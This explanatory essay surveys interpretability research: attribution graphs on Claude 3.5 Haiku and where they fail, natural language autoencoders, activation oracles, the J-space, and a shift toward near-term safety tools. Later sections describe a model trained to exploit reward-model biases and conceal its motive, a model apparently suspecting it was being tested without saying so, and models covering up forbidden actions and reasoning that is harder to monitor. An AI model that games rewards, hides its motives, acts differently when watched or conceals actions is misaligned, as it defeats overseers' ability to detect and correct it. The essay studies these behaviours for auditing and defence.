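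The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph on Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

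They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't American states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

The Sacramento result is good evidence for an intermediate step, since we would have no reason to expect it if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. The step also doesn't seem to be a product of the transcoder, because Arora and colleagues found a similar step in Llama using only neurons.

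Other interventions are less informative than they look. Suppose a graph has a line from A to B and another from B to C. With attention frozen, the calculation that produced the first line practically guarantees that inhibiting A will weaken B, so the informative test is whether C and the answer change too. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But when they made the same change in the original model and its corrected replacement, the results diverged over the following layers. A graph therefore predicts the next step more reliably than the end of a long chain.

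### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

Many failures come from treating the model's attention patterns as fixed. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The induction rule explains it: find the previous "Aunt" and copy what came next. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

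Error nodes can hide a computation almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder's training data contained little text of this kind. Someone checking a model for safety would most want an explanation for unusual text like this.

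A graph that shows only active features can also miss the effect of a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

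### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A graph with no error nodes could still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could reproduce its training data perfectly and still compute its outputs differently from the model. In August 2025, Anthropic published a toy model in which a transcoder does this.

A smaller example, made up for illustration, shows how it can happen. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and handles them separately:

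$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

In the training data, the inputs are always both 0 or both 1. A transcoder could learn two features, one for each input, or it could learn a single feature, $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and write its value to both outputs. When both inputs are 1, $f$ and both outputs are 1. When both inputs are 0, $f$ and both outputs are 0. The error is zero, and a sparsity penalty favours the single feature for the same reason it favoured "red square" over "red" and "square".

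A graph based on this transcoder would have a path from $x_1$ to $y_2$, although the network contains no such connection. We can expose the mistake by changing $x_1$ to 0 and leaving $x_2$ at 1. The network's outputs are then 0 and 1, while the transcoder's are both 0. Training on more varied data would also help, since the wrong mechanism would increase the training loss on any example with only one input on. A language model's training data can't contain every combination of features, so researchers still have to check by intervention.

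Cross-layer transcoders risk hiding steps in the model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders had a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

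### From one prompt to a whole task

A transcoder also has connections that stay the same for every prompt. To find the direct connection between two features, we take the dot product of what the first writes and what the second reads. These fixed connections would be ideal for a fixed picture, but many of them are interference between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each connection $V_{s\to t}$ by how strongly the first feature is active when the second is:

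$$\text{weighted connection} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s\to t}$$

With this weighting, a connection of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, and a connection of 0.5 becomes 2 if the first feature always has strength 4 when the second is active. The weighting made many more of the strongest connections understandable. Its serious flaw is that when one feature reliably switches another off, their connection also becomes 0, because the two are never active together. The values also depend on the texts used to calculate the averages, and the method ignores connections that run through attention.

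Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 used weighted connections to tell similar-looking features apart. For example, a "green" feature that had no effect on an answer about the colour of grass connected mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which of several similar features would change an answer, seeing these connections improved its guesses modestly, moving the right feature from an average position of 0.46 to 0.38 on a scale where 0 is first and 1 is last.

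There may also be no single feature to put in a general diagram. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

The researchers had much more success when they limited the diagram to one task, adding two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could check what each feature did on every one. For 36 + 59, one path computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Another estimated the sum at about 92. Together they gave 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit.

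The connections between these features were mostly understandable and applied across the task, so they give something close to a fixed picture of how Haiku adds small numbers. But addition is an unusually easy case, and the team still made mistakes, such as labelling one feature "sum ends in 5" from text examples alone when it responded only to a 6 and a 9. Labels for features related to refusal or deception, where nobody can list all the inputs, are probably less accurate.

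Ameisen and colleagues still see the ultimate goal of circuit research as a graph whose units and connections hold for every input, and they say their own graphs fall short of it.

### Diagrams that readers can explore

Whoever draws a printed diagram has to decide in advance which details to leave out, but interactive viewers, such as HeadVis and the one that Ameisen and colleagues built for attribution graphs, let the reader choose. In the attribution-graph viewer, a reader can click on a node to see which texts activate the feature and which words it makes more likely. The reader can also follow the strongest lines backwards and group nodes into boxes. The simplified Dallas diagram has a handful of boxes, but a reader who doubts the "Texas" box can open it and inspect its features.

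The viewer eases the conflict between keeping the graph small enough to read and keeping its error low, because the reader never has to look at everything at once. Someone still has to find the important path among hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines, and two people may group the same nodes differently. The viewer also can't show anything missing from the graph, such as why a head attended to "Sally".

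### Turning an activation into text

Attribution graphs take a trained person a lot of time to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had a language model describe an activation in words. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so they scored each description by how well a second model could rebuild the activation from it.

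Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only this text and produces its own version, $\hat h$. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The team measured success as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

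where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

This reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and in some early runs the verbaliser produced garbled text while the score rose. The team prevented this by first training both models on summaries that Claude had written, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to 0.6–0.8. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the texts or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

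The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and they suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

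The team also changed activations by editing their descriptions. Opus 4.6 normally ends a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers took the description of the activation at the end of the first line, replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's stream changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

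### Invented details and a hidden motive

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description for the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens.

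The reconstruction score can't reliably identify these errors because it rates a description as a whole. On average, deleting a true statement lowered the score more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. The method is meant to describe what the model was thinking, but readers can't detect an invented claim about that by checking the prompt, as they can with an invented quotation.

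The researchers therefore tested the descriptions on a model whose hidden motive they already knew. This version of Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study that the systems that score AI answers share 52 biases. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded only if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour.

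According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The result depended on which layer the team chose. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

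Anthropic also used the method to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the transcripts had descriptions suggesting this unspoken suspicion, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so the contrast matters more than the exact percentages.

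The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes so much compute that applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each description also covers only one point in the computation. It doesn't show how that point connects to others or how the model arrived there.

### Asking about an activation

Activation oracles, which Anthropic presented in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher can ask an oracle whether the model being studied thinks it is being tested, instead of hoping that a general description will mention it. Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, such as what topic a model intends to discuss when it has instructions to talk about quantum mechanics.

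The wording of a direct question can suggest an answer. If an oracle says yes when asked whether the user seems Russian, its answer may only reflect the wording of the question. A verbaliser that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by ten percentage points in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a single, narrow set of training questions, so better-trained oracles may be less prone to these failures.

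Another weakness of oracles and verbalisers is that they are whole language models and can draw their own inferences. A statement may therefore describe something they inferred from the activation rather than something the original model represented. Sparse autoencoders largely avoid this problem.

### The part of a model that it can report on

In July 2026, Anthropic described a small set of internal representations that Claude can put into words and use flexibly in its reasoning. The researchers found them with the J-lens, the same tool that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons, and called them the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. The study compares them to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a limited amount of information becomes available to many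 brain processes at once.

Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost the abilities that depend on flexible reasoning. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with downloadable weights, in a commentary published alongside those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

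The J-space is small, readable and important to how the model reasons, which makes it attractive to diagram, but most of what the model does happens elsewhere. Anthropic reports that fluent speech, recall of simple facts and correct grammar don't depend on the J-space. A diagram of it would therefore probably leave out how a model chooses "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

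The readings can be noisy because the J-lens averages over many positions in many texts, some of which distort the result. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original.

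### Safety tools before a complete explanation

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. For years its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

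One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become less effective for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that models have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, and a summary of one transcript can help answer that. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text has progressed faster.

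People argue for a complete map partly because it would offer benefits that nothing else could. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, imagines engineers switching off the parts of a model responsible for deception and knowing exactly why it behaved strangely. Amodei argued in 2025 that people should understand how AI systems work inside before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. On that view, tools that help with this year's models are not enough.

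Making a map may also take much less work than most researchers assume, if Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable. The slow progress that made a full explanation look out of reach might then be due more to sparse autoencoders than to the networks. But Hyperdimensional's essay points out that Cammarata could be wrong about what follows even if neurons are readable, and the failures with "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question came from attention, which readable neurons don't explain.

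How much the missing map matters depends on the task. A monitor that reads activations while a model works can examine each input as it arrives, so it doesn't have to predict what the model would do on other inputs. It still has to be right about each one, and Lindsey writes that the current tools aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Certifying before release that a model will never try to deceive its users requires knowing what it would do on inputs nobody has tried, which summaries of past inputs can't establish.
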